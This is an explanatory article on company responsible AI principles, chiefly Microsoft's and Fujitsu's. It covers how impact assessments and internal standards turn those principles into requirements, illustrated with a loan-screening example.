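# Company responsible AI principles and the impact assessments that apply them

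## What are responsible AI principles and impact assessments?

Responsible AI principles are a company's published statement of the values its AI should respect, such as fairness or accountability. Microsoft, Google, IBM, Meta and the Japanese technology company Fujitsu all publish such principles. Each principle is usually a sentence or two long and covers everything the company makes. Microsoft and Fujitsu apply their principles to a single product through an impact assessment, which is a documented analysis of whom an AI system could benefit or harm, how, and what the company will do about it.

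Frontier safety frameworks are separate from responsible AI principles. Developers of the most advanced models use them to set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and to commit to stronger safeguards once a model crosses one. Responsible AI principles also cover ordinary products and harms, such as unfairly refusing someone credit.

### Two lists of principles

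Microsoft's *Principles and approach* lists six principles and attaches a design question to each:

- **Fairness.** AI should treat everyone fairly, including in how it allocates opportunities, resources and information.
- **Reliability and safety.** A system should work well across different conditions, even ones its makers never planned for.
- **Privacy and security.** A system should protect people's data and resist attack.
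- **Inclusiveness.** AI should serve people of all backgrounds and abilities.
- **Transparency.** People should be able to understand what a system can do.
- **Accountability.** Humans should answer for AI systems and keep control of them.

Fujitsu (2019) made five pledges in the *Fujitsu Group AI Commitment*, published that March:

1. Provide value to customers and society with AI, while considering the effects on end-users.
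2. Strive for "Human Centric AI", which treats people as ends in themselves and attends to fairness and safety so as to prevent discrimination and harm.
3. Strive for a sustainable society, with the United Nations' development goals as the reference point.
4. Strive for AI that respects and supports human decisions, by designing systems that can give the main reasons for a recommendation.
5. Emphasise transparency and accountability as a corporate responsibility, which includes tracing the causes if something goes seriously wrong.

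Fujitsu drew up the five pledges with AI4People, a European forum on the social impact of AI, and still presents them as its commitment.

The two lists overlap less than their shared vocabulary suggests. Fujitsu's pledges don't mention privacy, and Microsoft's principles don't mention sustainability. Part of the difference is probably due to Fujitsu's business, since it builds systems for other organisations and describes itself as a partner to enterprises. Fujitsu mostly promises to "strive" or "seek", while Microsoft writes about what AI "should" do. Neither list includes numerical targets or deadlines.

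Most lists of this kind appeared within a few years of each other. In *Putting AI ethics to work*, Ayling and Chapman date the first wave to 2016–2019 and describe it as a response to public worry about AI's effects on individuals and society. By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published principles, according to Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). Governments and international bodies were writing their own at the same time.

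In *Taking a Principled Approach to Development of AI (Part 2)*, from late 2019, Fujitsu argued that companies need AI principles because society will not accept AI it does not trust. Companies had published privacy policies once the public began to worry about privacy, and Fujitsu expected the same pressure to reach AI. Critics argued instead that industry published principles to signal virtue and delay regulation. Mittelstadt finds that charge hard to dismiss, because signing up to a vague code requires nothing of a developer and immediately improves its reputation. The wording of a company's principles does not show which motive produced them, and the company could easily have had both.

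### From a principle to an audit

Suppose a bank buys an AI system that screens loan applications. The system refuses some applicants and passes the rest to a loan officer. The software company that built the system is the developer, and the bank is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses it.

The developer's *principle* is that AI should treat people fairly. Its *internal standard* is a rulebook that sets out how product teams should apply that principle. The rulebook might require the team to identify the groups most at risk, measure how often the system wrongly refuses each group, and get a manager's approval if the gap between groups exceeds a stated figure. Microsoft calls its rulebook the Responsible AI Standard.

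In the *impact assessment*, the team applies the rulebook to this one product before launch. It lists everyone with a stake in the system, including the bank, its loan officers and the applicants. It might notice that the system will tend to refuse recent immigrants because they have no credit history, and that a refusal could push them towards a more expensive lender. It then proposes a mitigation, a change that makes the harm less likely or less severe, such as having a loan officer review each of those refusals. Some risk remains, because a busy officer may just agree with the system. Somebody has to decide whether this residual risk is acceptable.

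A *test* produces evidence. For example, the team could run the system on old applications from people who repaid their loans and count how many it would have refused in each group. An *audit* comes later, when someone independent of the team judges the assessment, the test results and the system's record against the standard or the law.

Ayling and Chapman also distinguish assessment, which predicts possible effects, from audit, which examines what is already happening. They add that auditors need records, which AI developers often have not kept. They also found that people use the two words loosely or interchangeably, so a company that announces an "audit" may mean a checklist that its own staff filled in.

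*Assembling Accountability* (2021), a report from the New York research institute Data & Society, describes an "impact" more narrowly than the word suggests, as a measurable stand-in for a harm. For the loan system, a higher rate of wrongful refusals in one group is an impact, and the harm is that a family cannot buy a car to get to work. A team can reduce the impact without doing much about the harm. The report also points out that a system can do harm while working exactly as its makers intended. For example, an accurate loan screener would do harm if a lender used it to find desperate people and charge them more.

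### Where impact assessments came from

Most impact assessments are modeled on environmental ones. The US National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, made federal agencies study the consequences of a project before approving it. Data & Society describe a typical case from 2014, when the oil company Anadarko wanted to drill dozens of gas wells across 1,840 acres of federal land in Wyoming. It hired consultants, who recorded the state of the air, soil, water and wildlife and estimated what the wells would change. They compared the plan with a smaller one and with building nothing. The federal Bureau of Land Management, which had the power to refuse the permit, published the findings and took public comments before deciding to issue it.

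Privacy impact assessments, modelled on environmental ones, followed in the 1990s, and the European Union's data protection law later required a version of them from companies that process personal data in risky ways. Companies also began to commission human rights assessments, sometimes after a scandal, as Nike did following allegations of child labour in its supply chain. These later assessments lacked much of what had constrained Anadarko. The table draws on Data & Society's comparison, and the last row describes an AI assessment that a company carries out voluntarily.

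| Assessment | Publication | Public comment | Who can demand changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental (US, as of 2021) | Law requires it | Law requires it | A separate permitting agency |
| Privacy (US federal agencies) | Law requires it | Often little more than notice | Mainly the agency itself |
| Data protection (EU) | Company decides | Often little more than notice | The company, under a regulator's supervision |
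| Human rights | Company decides | Interviews with people whose rights are at stake | The company itself |
| Voluntary company AI assessment | Company decides | Company decides | The company itself |

Company AI assessments kept the steps that a team can do on its own, such as describing the system before launch, listing possible effects and proposing mitigations. They generally dropped compulsory publication, public comment and the outside authority. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) found that human rights and privacy assessments also lacked an outside authority, and that the organisation under assessment decided whether its own answers were good enough. That falls short of accountability in the usual sense, which requires an organisation to explain itself to somebody who can impose consequences.

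*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), an early proposal for AI in government, included public disclosure, a comment period and a further period for legal challenge. It covered public agencies, though, so private companies choosing their own procedures had no obligation to follow it.

Under the US environmental law, agencies had to reply formally to every public comment, as *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) notes, although the same work finds that piecemeal assessments often ended up justifying projects already under way. The procedure had real force when people could go to court over it. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) recounts how communities living beside polluting sites challenged assessments as incomplete for ignoring environmental racism. The communities had no direct right to a cleaner neighbourhood, but they used their right to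 a complete assessment to get agencies to study the harm.

That gain has since proved fragile in the United States. In February 2025 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality told agencies to leave environmental justice out of their assessments, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. That summer several agencies limited public comment and made publishing a draft optional. The Council's *CEQ NEPA Rulemaking* records the final rule of 8 January 2026 that removed its government-wide regulations, though the Act remains in force. In the European Union, an environmental assessment must still come before approval, and the European Commission's *Environmental assessments* describes public participation as a key part of the process. How strict a precedent environmental review sets for AI assessment therefore depends on the country and year.

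### Why "be fair" is not an instruction

Impact assessments are meant to help engineers work out what to build, which they cannot do from a principle alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply to the bank for a loan, and that 80 in group A and 50 in group B would repay. A screener that predicted repayment perfectly would approve everyone who would repay and nobody else, so it would approve 80% of group A and 50% of group B. To equalize the approval rates while making the same total number of loans, the bank would have to approve 65 people from each group. It would then refuse 15 people in group A who would have repaid and lend to 15 in group B who would not. Either design could reasonably be called fair, and an engineer who has read only the principle cannot tell which one the company wants.

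Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, made the best-known version of the argument that agreement on AI principles proves little. Fairness and dignity are "essentially contested concepts," meaning people can sincerely and rationally interpret them in different ways that lead to different requirements. Each step from principle to norm to technical requirement needs its own justification, and in practice companies leave those steps to developers. Of the 169 AI ethics documents that Ayling and Chapman collected, only 39 offered a practical tool for applying principles.

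Medicine has used four broad principles for decades: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Mittelstadt argues that they work in medicine because of the conditions that support them, and that AI development lacks four of these conditions.

1. **Common aims and fiduciary duties.** Doctors share the aim of helping the patient and have a duty to put the patient's interests first. A company's developers owe that kind of duty to shareholders. In the loan case the applicant is not even the customer.
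2. **Professional history and norms.** Medicine has centuries of argument about what makes a good doctor, and it rewrote its rules after atrocities such as the Nazi experiments and the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines and share no such history.
3. **Proven methods of translation.** Ethics committees, professional boards and a stock of precedents turn medical principles into everyday decisions. Methods for building values into software exist, but researchers had tried them mostly in universities, where commercial pressure is weaker.
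4. **Legal and professional accountability.** A negligent doctor can face a malpractice suit or lose the licence to practise. A software engineer whom a professional association expels can go on working.

One study found that the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis covering other occupations found that merely having a code had no discernible effect. Codes did make a difference where organisations enforced them and built them into their culture, so a company's AI principles may have an effect if it does the same.

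Part of the argument is out of date, because no general law on AI existed when Mittelstadt wrote and the EU now has one, the AI Act. Fujitsu says it discontinues any system the Act would prohibit. But the Act creates no equivalent of a medical licence, and it gives no one a duty to a loan applicant like the one a doctor has to a patient.

*What Do We Teach to Engineering Students* replies that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, the philosophers who formulated the four medical principles, derived them from common morality, the basic norms that they thought people share everywhere. If that is right, the principles apply to AI as much as to medicine, since a biased risk score in a courtroom is a matter of justice in the same sense as a biased hospital. This answers anyone who thinks the principles are foreign to AI, but it hardly addresses Mittelstadt's main complaint, which is about institutions.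 An engineer may fully accept the principle of justice and still have to choose between approving 80 and 50 people or 65 and 65.

*Embedded ethics* offers a better, more modest reply. It accepts the contrast with medicine but argues that the problem with principles is less severe in a narrow field, such as medical AI. An assessment of a single loan screener narrows the question further. The team knows who applies and how a refusal affects them, and in many countries discrimination law already rules out some of the possible answers. Mittelstadt asked for case studies of real systems, documentation and independent audits. A good assessment provides a case study and documentation, though the developer who writes it still has no special duty to the applicant.

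## How does Microsoft turn its principles into requirements?

Microsoft turns its principles into requirements through an internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the company wrote the first version in 2019, updated it in 2022 and has now rebuilt it. Microsoft published the full text of the 2022 version as *Responsible AI Standard, v2* (2022), so outsiders can trace a principle to an instruction. It has described the new version but does not appear to have published the text.

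### Principles, goals and requirements

The 2022 Standard divides the six principles into 17 goals. Each goal is an outcome that a system should achieve and has a code, such as F2 for the second fairness goal. Most goals have numbered requirements, 87 in all, which are the actions the product team must take.

| Goal | Intended outcome | Systems it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Impact assessment | The team has assessed the system's impact | All |
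| A2 Oversight of significant adverse impacts | High-impact systems get extra oversight | All |
| A3 Fit for purpose | The system solves the problem it is meant to solve | All |
| A4 Data governance and management | The team manages its data properly | All |
| A5 Human oversight and control | People can supervise and override the system | All |
| T1 System intelligibility for decision making | People can interpret the outputs | Those that inform decisions by or about people |
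| T2 Communication to stakeholders | Customers know what the system can and can't do | All |
| T3 Disclosure of AI interaction | People know they are dealing with AI | Those that imitate a human, or make realistic images, audio or video |
| F1 Quality of service | The system works about equally well for different groups | Those that might serve some groups worse, if Microsoft could fix this by building them differently |
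| F2 Allocation of resources and opportunities | Gaps between groups are as small as possible | Those that affect who gets finance, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or social welfare |
| F3 Minimisation of stereotyping, demeaning and erasing outputs | The system portrays groups without demeaning or ignoring them | Those that describe or depict people, cultures or society |
| RS1 Reliability and safety guidance | The system works reliably within known conditions | All |
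| RS2 Failures and remediations | The team can fix predictable failures quickly | All |
| RS3 Ongoing monitoring, feedback and evaluation | The team finds and fixes problems after release | All |
| PS1 Privacy Standard compliance | The system protects privacy | Those under Microsoft's Privacy Standard |
| PS2 Security Policy compliance | The system is secure | Those under Microsoft's Security Policy |
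| I1 Accessibility Standards compliance | The system is inclusive | Those under Microsoft's Accessibility Standards |

Nine goals apply to every AI system, and five depend on what the system does. The other three, PS1, PS2 and I1, depend on whether another Microsoft policy covers the system. They have no requirements of their own and refer the team to those policies. The published inclusiveness principle covers people of all backgrounds and abilities, but its only goal is about accessibility. The fairness goals cover some of the rest.

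F2 shows how specific the requirements can be. A team building a system that allocates something important has to take nine steps:

1. Identify and prioritise the demographic groups at risk, including groups defined by a combination of factors.
2. Check whether the data include those groups, and collect more where they don't.
3. Choose the metrics and the data for an evaluation.
4. Set a maximum difference between the rates at which groups receive the resource.
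5. Test the system against that maximum.
6. Rework the design to shrink the differences, and consult an attorney about any trade-offs.
7. Document any "justifiable factors" that account for the differences that remain.
8. Record the results and decide how often to repeat the test.
9. Tell customers about the remaining differences and the factors behind them.

F2 requires a team to compare groups and tell customers what it finds, which is much more specific than the principle that AI should treat everyone fairly. Microsoft leaves the team to decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

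F2 also partly settles what "fair" means. Because it compares the rates at which groups receive loans, it favours approving 65% of both groups in the bank example over approving 80% of one and 50% of the other. But a team could build the 80/50 version and record the difference in repayment as a justifiable factor. Microsoft gives examples of such factors for F1, including background noise in speech recognition, but none for F2, so whether repayment qualifies probably depends on the team and its attorney.

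Other requirements apply after release. RS2 requires a team to plan how it would withdraw a faulty version and to record how long it would take to do so everywhere the system runs. RS3 requires it to give the general public a way to submit feedback. If evidence shows that a system isn't fit for one of its intended uses, the team must fix the problem, discontinue the system, or stop promoting that use and warn existing customers. It must also correct the documentation.

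### The five parts of the assessment form

A1 requires every team to complete an impact assessment on a company form. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) is the public edition of the form, and Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) explains how to fill it in. The Guide's example is an imaginary hospital system called HEROS, which predicts how long patients will stay so that staff can allocate beds.

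Part 1 covers *system information*. The team describes in plain language what it is building and why, where it will release the system and who will review the assessment. It also lists the intended uses, stating for each one who will use the system, for what purpose and in what setting. Microsoft advises teams to begin by listing every use they can think of, however outlandish, and then to sort the list:

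- An *intended use* is one that the team designs and tests for. The HEROS team had two: allocating beds and scheduling nurses' shifts.
- An *unsupported use* is one that the team can foresee but has not designed or tested for, or that it advises customers to avoid. For example, an insurer might refuse to pay for a stay longer than HEROS predicted, or a hospital might turn patients away because HEROS predicted it would be full.
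- A *misuse* can be deliberate or accidental. For example, staff might hack into HEROS to change nurses' shifts.

In part 2, *intended uses*, the team answers a set of questions about each intended use. The team first gives evidence that the system would solve the problem. The Guide warns, for example, that pictures of people smiling don't realistically represent emotion, because emotion is internal.

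The team then lists the stakeholders for that use, with the potential benefits and harms to each. Microsoft provides ten prompts to help identify stakeholders. Six concern people directly involved with the system, such as its users, the people it makes predictions about and anyone who might attack it. The other four concern people it affects indirectly, such as relatives, bystanders, communities and regulators.

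The HEROS team listed emergency and scheduled surgery patients separately. Staff are under more stress in an emergency, and the predictions may be less accurate because some emergency patients have no medical history on file. The team left out past patients, whose anonymised data was used for training, because the finished system could not affect them.

The team looks for harms by working through another set of prompts, which follow the Standard's goals. The HEROS team, for example, used the prompt on human oversight to consider what would happen if the system allocated beds automatically and got a prediction wrong. Part 2 also has tables for the demographic groups that each fairness goal should protect, and tick-boxes for how mature the technology is, how complex its task and surroundings are, and how much control people have.

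Part 3, *adverse impact*, begins with Restricted Uses, which are uses that law or company policy limits. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, the central team that oversees the Standard, keeps the list and updates it, so teams have to check it at every review. The Template and the Guide refer to the list but don't include it. The team completing the assessment then records unsupported uses, known limitations, predictable failures and possible misuse. It also records how failure or misuse would affect stakeholders and whether marginalised groups would suffer more.

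Part 3 ends with the three triggers for a Sensitive Use, Microsoft's category for AI that needs extra review. The team has to report a system if its use *or misuse* could do any of the following:

- affect someone's legal status or rights, or their access to credit, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or social welfare, including the terms on which they get it;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury;
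- restrict or undermine someone's human rights.

One trigger is enough. The team then has to follow any additional requirements that come out of the review.

In Part 4, *data requirements*, the team states what data the system needs, given its uses, stakeholders and the places where it will operate, and judges whether any existing data are good enough. In one of the Guide's examples, a system trained on data from British hospitals would need retraining on local data before hospitals elsewhere used it.

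Part 5 is the *summary of impact*. The team gathers the harms from the rest of the form into one table. Beside each harm, it writes the goal that addresses it, if any, and its first ideas for a mitigation. It then marks which of the 17 goals apply and must explain any "No". The team must meet all the requirements under each goal that applies.

The team should complete the form early, typically while defining the product, and needs every required approval before development starts. At a minimum, the manager responsible for the product checks that the form is complete. Each reviewer also confirms in the sign-off table that team members with different expertise, such as engineers and designers, worked on the form. The team then has to review and update the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage.

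The first sign-off comes before development, so much of what reviewers approve is a plan. One potential HEROS harm involved patients from low-income backgrounds, who may have a history of short hospital stays because they couldn't afford longer ones. The system could learn from this to predict short stays for them even when they are very ill. The team matched the harm to F2 and wrote that it would compare predictions across groups and reassess the design if it found a disparity. That is reasonable when there is nothing to test yet, but it makes the later updates more important than the first sign-off.

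### A constructed example: the loan screener

The invented entries below show how a Microsoft team might fill in the form if it were building the bank's loan screener. Only the form's structure and the text of the goals come from Microsoft.

| Part of the form | The team's entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Intended use | Loan officers use the system at the bank's offices to screen applications for personal loans. It refuses some applicants and passes the rest to an officer. |
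| 2. Stakeholders | Applicants, their families, loan officers, the bank, the financial regulator, fraudsters |
| 2. Benefit to applicants | Faster answers |
| 2. Harm to applicants | The system may refuse recent immigrants who would have repaid, because they have no local credit history. Some will turn to a more expensive lender. |
| 3. Misuse | A lender uses the system to find desperate people and charge them more. |
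| 3. Sensitive Use | Yes. The system affects access to credit. |
| 4. Data | Past loans from the same country, including enough loans to recent immigrants to test on. The bank doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid. |
| 5. Goal | F2, allocation of resources and opportunities |
| 5. Planned mitigation | Let the system consider rent and utility payments as well as credit history. Have an officer review every refusal of someone with no credit history. |

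Under the fourth step of F2, the team might then set a requirement that approval rates for recent immigrants and other applicants differ by no more than five percentage points. If a test shows a gap of 12 points, the team has to rework the design, document any justifiable factors behind the gap and tell the bank about any gap that remains.

So the principle that AI should treat everyone fairly has become a number that somebody can check, the gap in approval rates. But that gap doesn't measure part of the harm the team was worried about, which was people ending up with expensive lenders. It also doesn't separate wrongful refusals from justified ones. For that the team would need other goals, such as A3, under which it sets acceptable levels for each type of error, and F1, under which it compares performance between groups.

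The planned mitigation, having an officer review refusals, is a form of human oversight, so A5 also applies. The team must help officers understand when to override the system and how to guard against "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on its outputs. It must also test a near-final version to see whether officers can do this in realistic conditions. These requirements address well the worry that a busy officer will just agree with the system, provided that officers are as busy in the test as they are at the bank.

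T1 covers the applicants too, because the Standard includes people subject to a decision among those who should be able to interpret the system's behaviour. The Guide's example is a system that predicts college admission and suggests what might have changed the result, such as higher grades. A loan-screening system could show a refused applicant that the problem was a missing credit history.

### Harms that match no goal

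The heading of the goal column in the summary table includes the words "if applicable", so a team can list a harm without a goal beside it. Microsoft tells teams to discuss these harms and develop mitigations for them, and the Template adds that potential reviewers should join the discussion. But no goal then requires the team to set a target for the harm, test for it or tell customers about it.

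The loan screener's electricity use is an example, since none of the 17 goals covers sustainability. Job losses among loan officers are harder to classify. The first Sensitive Use trigger mentions access to employment, so the Office of Responsible AI might consider them. But F2 is about systems that allocate jobs, and the screener allocates loans.

Teams are also less likely to notice such harms, because the prompts for finding harms follow the same goals as the prompts for mitigating them. The Guide does include some open-ended prompts for part 3, such as thinking like a hacker or imagining a very negative news story about the system. A team that takes the news story seriously could easily come up with "Bank replaces staff with AI", but a team in a hurry could go through the goals one by one and miss that harm.

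A loose match is probably a more common problem than no match. For T2, teams ask whether a better understanding of what the system can or can't do could mitigate the harm, and the answer is yes for almost any harm. Microsoft's example is a voice transcription system for hospital patients who speak many languages. The system works badly in a noisy emergency admissions area, and the suggested mitigation is to tell stakeholders about this limitation. Hospital staff would then know not to rely on the system there, but it would work no better for the patients.

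### The team decides whom to assess

The product team decides what the system is for and whom it might affect. This makes sense because hardly anyone else knows enough at the start of a project, and engineers who have thought through a harm themselves may be more willing to design around it. Microsoft also pushes teams to think broadly about stakeholders and to name at least one for each prompt if they can.

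Much of the form depends on these early choices, because the detailed analysis in part 2 covers only intended uses. When the HEROS team classed an insurer's refusal to pay as an unsupported use, it no longer had to make a separate table of stakeholders, benefits and harms for that use. It still had to list the use and tell customers that the system did not support it, but that would do little to help a patient with an unpaid hospital bill. In the loan example, the team could also class a lender's targeting of desperate people as unsupported.

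The Sensitive Use triggers are a partial safeguard because teams have to check every use and misuse against them, including unsupported uses. The HEROS team found that all five uses on its list were sensitive and submitted the system for review. A high-stakes system should therefore still reach the Office of Responsible AI even if its list of intended uses is narrow, as long as the team thought of the dangerous use and answered honestly.

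There is no similar safeguard for the choice of demographic groups. F2 tests compare only the groups that the team has identified. If the loan team lists women, older people and ethnic minorities but not recent immigrants, the screener could meet every target while still rejecting immigrants who would have repaid. A reviewer or an immigrant might notice the omission. But Microsoft recommends, and does not require, working with members of the affected groups, so a team can meet all nine F2 requirements without speaking to any loan applicants.

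General-purpose technology is even harder to assess this way. If a system is a platform that customers could use in many settings, Microsoft tells the team to list "one or a few examples" of its uses. That may be enough for a speech recognition service, but a few examples leave out nearly all the uses of a large language model, which range from legal advice to companionship.

### The re-engineered Standard of 2026

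Microsoft explains that developers used to assess risk mainly for a single model with a defined use, whereas current products often combine several models with outside tools and data. Some are agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with limited supervision. Microsoft added requirements for generative AI in 2023 and later issued guidance on subjects such as memory and agents that operate a computer. Mitchell (2026) reported the revised Standard in *Microsoft revamps responsible AI rules amid agentic risks* on 2 September 2026. According to Microsoft's web summary of the *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, the revised Standard incorporates policies that used to be separate.

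The new Standard has two chapters. The *Developer Chapter* covers AI that Microsoft builds, including custom systems for particular customers. It divides the technology into three layers:

- *Models*, such as MAI-Image-2, which generates images from text.
- *Platform services*, such as Foundry Agent Service, which customers use to build and run AI agents.
- *Applications*, such as Bing Image Creator, which people use directly.

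Microsoft applied safeguards to its image model MAI-Image-2 at several layers. The model's developers filtered violent and abusive images out of its training data. Before offering it to customers through Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI, the team added filters for harmful requests and outputs. Teams that put image models into consumer applications added their own checks on prompts and finished pictures, along with guidance for users. Under the 2022 form, a team would have had to guess the model's eventual uses from the start, whereas now each layer can have requirements that suit what its developers know and control.

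Within each layer, *core requirements* always apply and *scenario requirements* apply only in specific cases, such as agents or the most advanced models. The first core requirement is to "know" the technology, which means checking whether it has capabilities or uses that trigger further requirements. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) gives the example of systems with the most significant hacking and cyber-defence capabilities, which face some of the company's strictest measures.

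Microsoft has also changed how teams find out which requirements apply to them. In 2022, teams decided for themselves by marking each goal "Yes" or "No". Employees now answer a few factual questions about a generative AI product, and software directs them to the relevant requirements. Microsoft has added quality checks on the results. The new process should make it harder to avoid a requirement by reading it narrowly, although it still depends on accurate answers.

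The new *Deployer Chapter* applies when Microsoft uses another company's AI application, whether for its own employees or for the public through its websites and products. Its four objectives are to assess the application, deploy it responsibly, detect and respond to problems, and inform users. A team first studies the original developer's documentation and checks for Sensitive and Restricted Uses. A restricted deployment cannot go ahead. For other deployments, the team assesses the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse, adds mitigations, and records the residual risk with its reasons for proceeding.

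This chapter would apply to Microsoft if the company bought a recruitment tool from someone else and used it to screen job applicants. Despite its name, the chapter doesn't bind Microsoft's customers. It wouldn't cover a bank that bought a loan screener from Microsoft, even though the bank would be a deployer in the ordinary sense.

The *Sensitive Interactions Policy*, one of the scenario requirements, covers AI that holds open-ended conversations, remembers its users and adapts to them over time. Teams must use techniques that prevent the system from behaving as if it were human. They must also set boundaries that help users avoid becoming emotionally entangled with it. The policy gives young people stronger protection.

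This policy fills a gap in the 2022 Standard, which had no goal specifically addressing dependence on chatbots. Disclosure under T3 doesn't help much, because someone who grows dependent on a chatbot may already know that it is AI. The chatbot could still have triggered a Sensitive Use review because of the risk of psychological injury. Scenario requirements let Microsoft respond to a newly recognised harm without rewriting the whole Standard. Microsoft can also change or drop these requirements just as easily, and outsiders might not notice.

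### What Microsoft has published

The text of Microsoft's new Responsible AI Standard isn't public. The September announcement directs readers to the Transparency Report, which describes the Standard's structure but doesn't reproduce its requirements. That month, Microsoft's principles page still offered a document called "The Microsoft Responsible AI Standard" without stating which version it was. Microsoft says that more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped develop the new Standard, and that it also gathered views from outside experts.

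It is also unclear whether Microsoft still uses the 2022 assessment form. *Responsible AI*, a Microsoft article on its internal practice that was online in January 2026, describes a process that had already moved beyond a standalone document. A team registered its system in an internal tool during the design phase and later completed a more thorough "release assessment", which covered data, potential harms and mitigations. The article still called the process an impact assessment and recommended the 2022 Guide and Template to other organisations. In March 2026, Microsoft's *Tools and practices* page still featured both documents.

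All of that came before the new Standard. The Transparency Report refers to "risk assessments" and doesn't mention the 2022 form. Microsoft may have replaced the form, renamed it or built its questions into the internal tool, but the published material doesn't show which.

The Sensitive Use triggers have barely changed, so a Microsoft team building the loan screener today would still have to report it for review. Outsiders can't tell whether the team would still have to set a maximum gap in approval rates, or notify the bank when the screener exceeded it.

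## How does Fujitsu trace ethical risks through a system?

In Fujitsu's AI Ethics Impact Assessment, an analyst draws a diagram of an AI system and the people around it, then checks every link in the diagram against a published ethics guideline. Fujitsu (2022) released the method for free on 21 February 2022. The company complained that guidelines are written in ordinary language, so designers interpret them differently and it is hard to tell whether a team has covered everything. Fujitsu wanted a procedure that developers and their customers could follow without being experts in ethics.

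### Looking for risks in interactions

The method assumes that analysts can tie ethical risks to interactions. An interaction is a link between two parts of a system, between a part and a person, or between two people. Examples include the effect of training data on a model and a loan officer's reply to an applicant.

Sachiko Onodera, a Fujitsu researcher, used apple grading to explain the idea at an October 2022 webinar, which the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives wrote up in *Risk Chain Model to Practice* (2022). If a farmer uses image recognition to grade apples from the farm's own orchard, there is no ethical problem. If an agricultural organisation uses the same software to grade everybody's apples, it is in effect ranking the farmers. This second use creates a link between the organisation and the farmers.

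The assumption came from a small number of cases. In *AI Ethics Impact Assessment based on Requirement Engineering*, Nitta, Ohashi and colleagues describe how the Fujitsu team took three fairness problems from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. The three problems concerned credit card applications, recruitment and the prediction of reoffending. The team drew a diagram of the parts and people in each case and marked where the unfairness and its causes appeared. It then used two published use cases and three interviews with image-recognition projects to sort the parts and people into types.

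These types let Fujitsu apply one checklist to different systems. A loan officer and a judge are both "business users", because they use AI in their work. A loan applicant and a defendant are both "judgment targets", the people the system evaluates.

The assumption is hard to disprove because almost any harm affects someone, and an analyst can usually find a link that leads to that person. But some questions, such as whether a bank should let software refuse people at all, are about the whole system rather than any one link. A diagram of one bank also wouldn't show that if every bank bought the same screener, someone it wrongly refused would have nowhere else to go.

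### The AI ethics model

The checklist is a table that Fujitsu calls the AI ethics model. It connects each requirement of an ethics guideline to the places in a system where someone could violate it. Fujitsu built the published model from the 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, written by an expert group that the European Commission set up.

The model has four levels. The top level consists of the guidelines' seven requirements:

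- human agency and oversight: people can make their own choices and supervise the system
- technical robustness and safety: the system works reliably and resists attack
- privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data and manages all its data properly
- transparency: people can trace and understand how the system reaches its results
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to everyone
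- societal and environmental well-being: developers consider the effects on society and nature
- accountability: someone answers for the system and its results

The levels below divide these into more specific demands, using the expert group's own assessment list. For the lower two levels, the team also worked backwards from use cases and past incidents, asking what property a system would have needed to avoid the problem. The team borrowed this combination of working from the guideline and from cases from a model of software quality. Starting from the guideline is meant to ensure that everything in it is covered, and starting from real cases is meant to keep the lower levels from becoming needlessly detailed.

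One path through the four levels runs from "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness" to "unfair bias avoidance", then to "validity of final decisions" and finally to "group fairness". The last entry is an *AI ethical characteristic*, a property that an ethical system should have. Each characteristic comes with a description, an example of a risk and at least one type of interaction. This is a simplified extract from the table that Nitta and colleagues published:

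| Interaction | Characteristic | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI model to inference result | Group fairness | Results differ between protected groups by no more than a tolerated amount |
| AI model to inference result | Individual fairness | Two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, get the same treatment |
| Business user to judgment target | Maintenance of social trust | Using the system does not damage stakeholders' trust |
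| Business user to judgment target | Validity of evaluation | Someone has confirmed that it is valid to judge people from the system's output |

An "inference result" is what the model produces, such as a recommendation to refuse a loan.

The table lists both group fairness and individual fairness for the same interaction. These can conflict, so the analyst has to decide between them. In the earlier bank example, approving 65% of both groups would probably mean treating some otherwise identical applicants differently because of their group. The analyst also has to decide how large a difference is tolerable, as a Microsoft team does under F2.

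### The three steps

1. *Draw the system diagram.* The analyst starts from the system's specifications and a description of how people will use it, then draws the parts, the stakeholders and an arrow for each interaction. According to Fujitsu's *AI Ethics*, the practice guide includes a sheet of common diagram patterns to adapt.
2. *Look up the characteristics.* For each arrow, the analyst finds the matching type of interaction in the AI ethics model and copies out the characteristics attached to it.
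3. *Describe the violations.* For each characteristic, the analyst writes down a situation in this particular system that would violate it. That situation is the risk.

Only the lookup is mechanical. In the third step, a person has to turn a general property into a concrete event, and there may be several ways to do so. For example, Fujitsu lists three possible failures in the link between a system's user and the person the system evaluates: the user might rely too much on the AI's results, interpret them selectively, or ignore them.

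Onodera also presented the method to the Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA), an industry and research body, and JDLA's *Study Group 'AI governance and its Evaluation' Report on the Session #3* (2022) records the discussion. The third step requires someone who knows the business, because some of the characteristics the lookup returns may not correspond to real risks, depending on the system's purpose and the country's culture and ethics. People also have to decide which risks are acceptable and how to handle the rest.

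The first step also needs judgement, and mistakes there affect the final result. If an analyst forgets a stakeholder, for example, the lookup returns no risks for that person. The diagram also goes out of date, because the number of interactions often grows once a system is in use. JDLA therefore recommends repeating the analysis whenever the system's scope changes.

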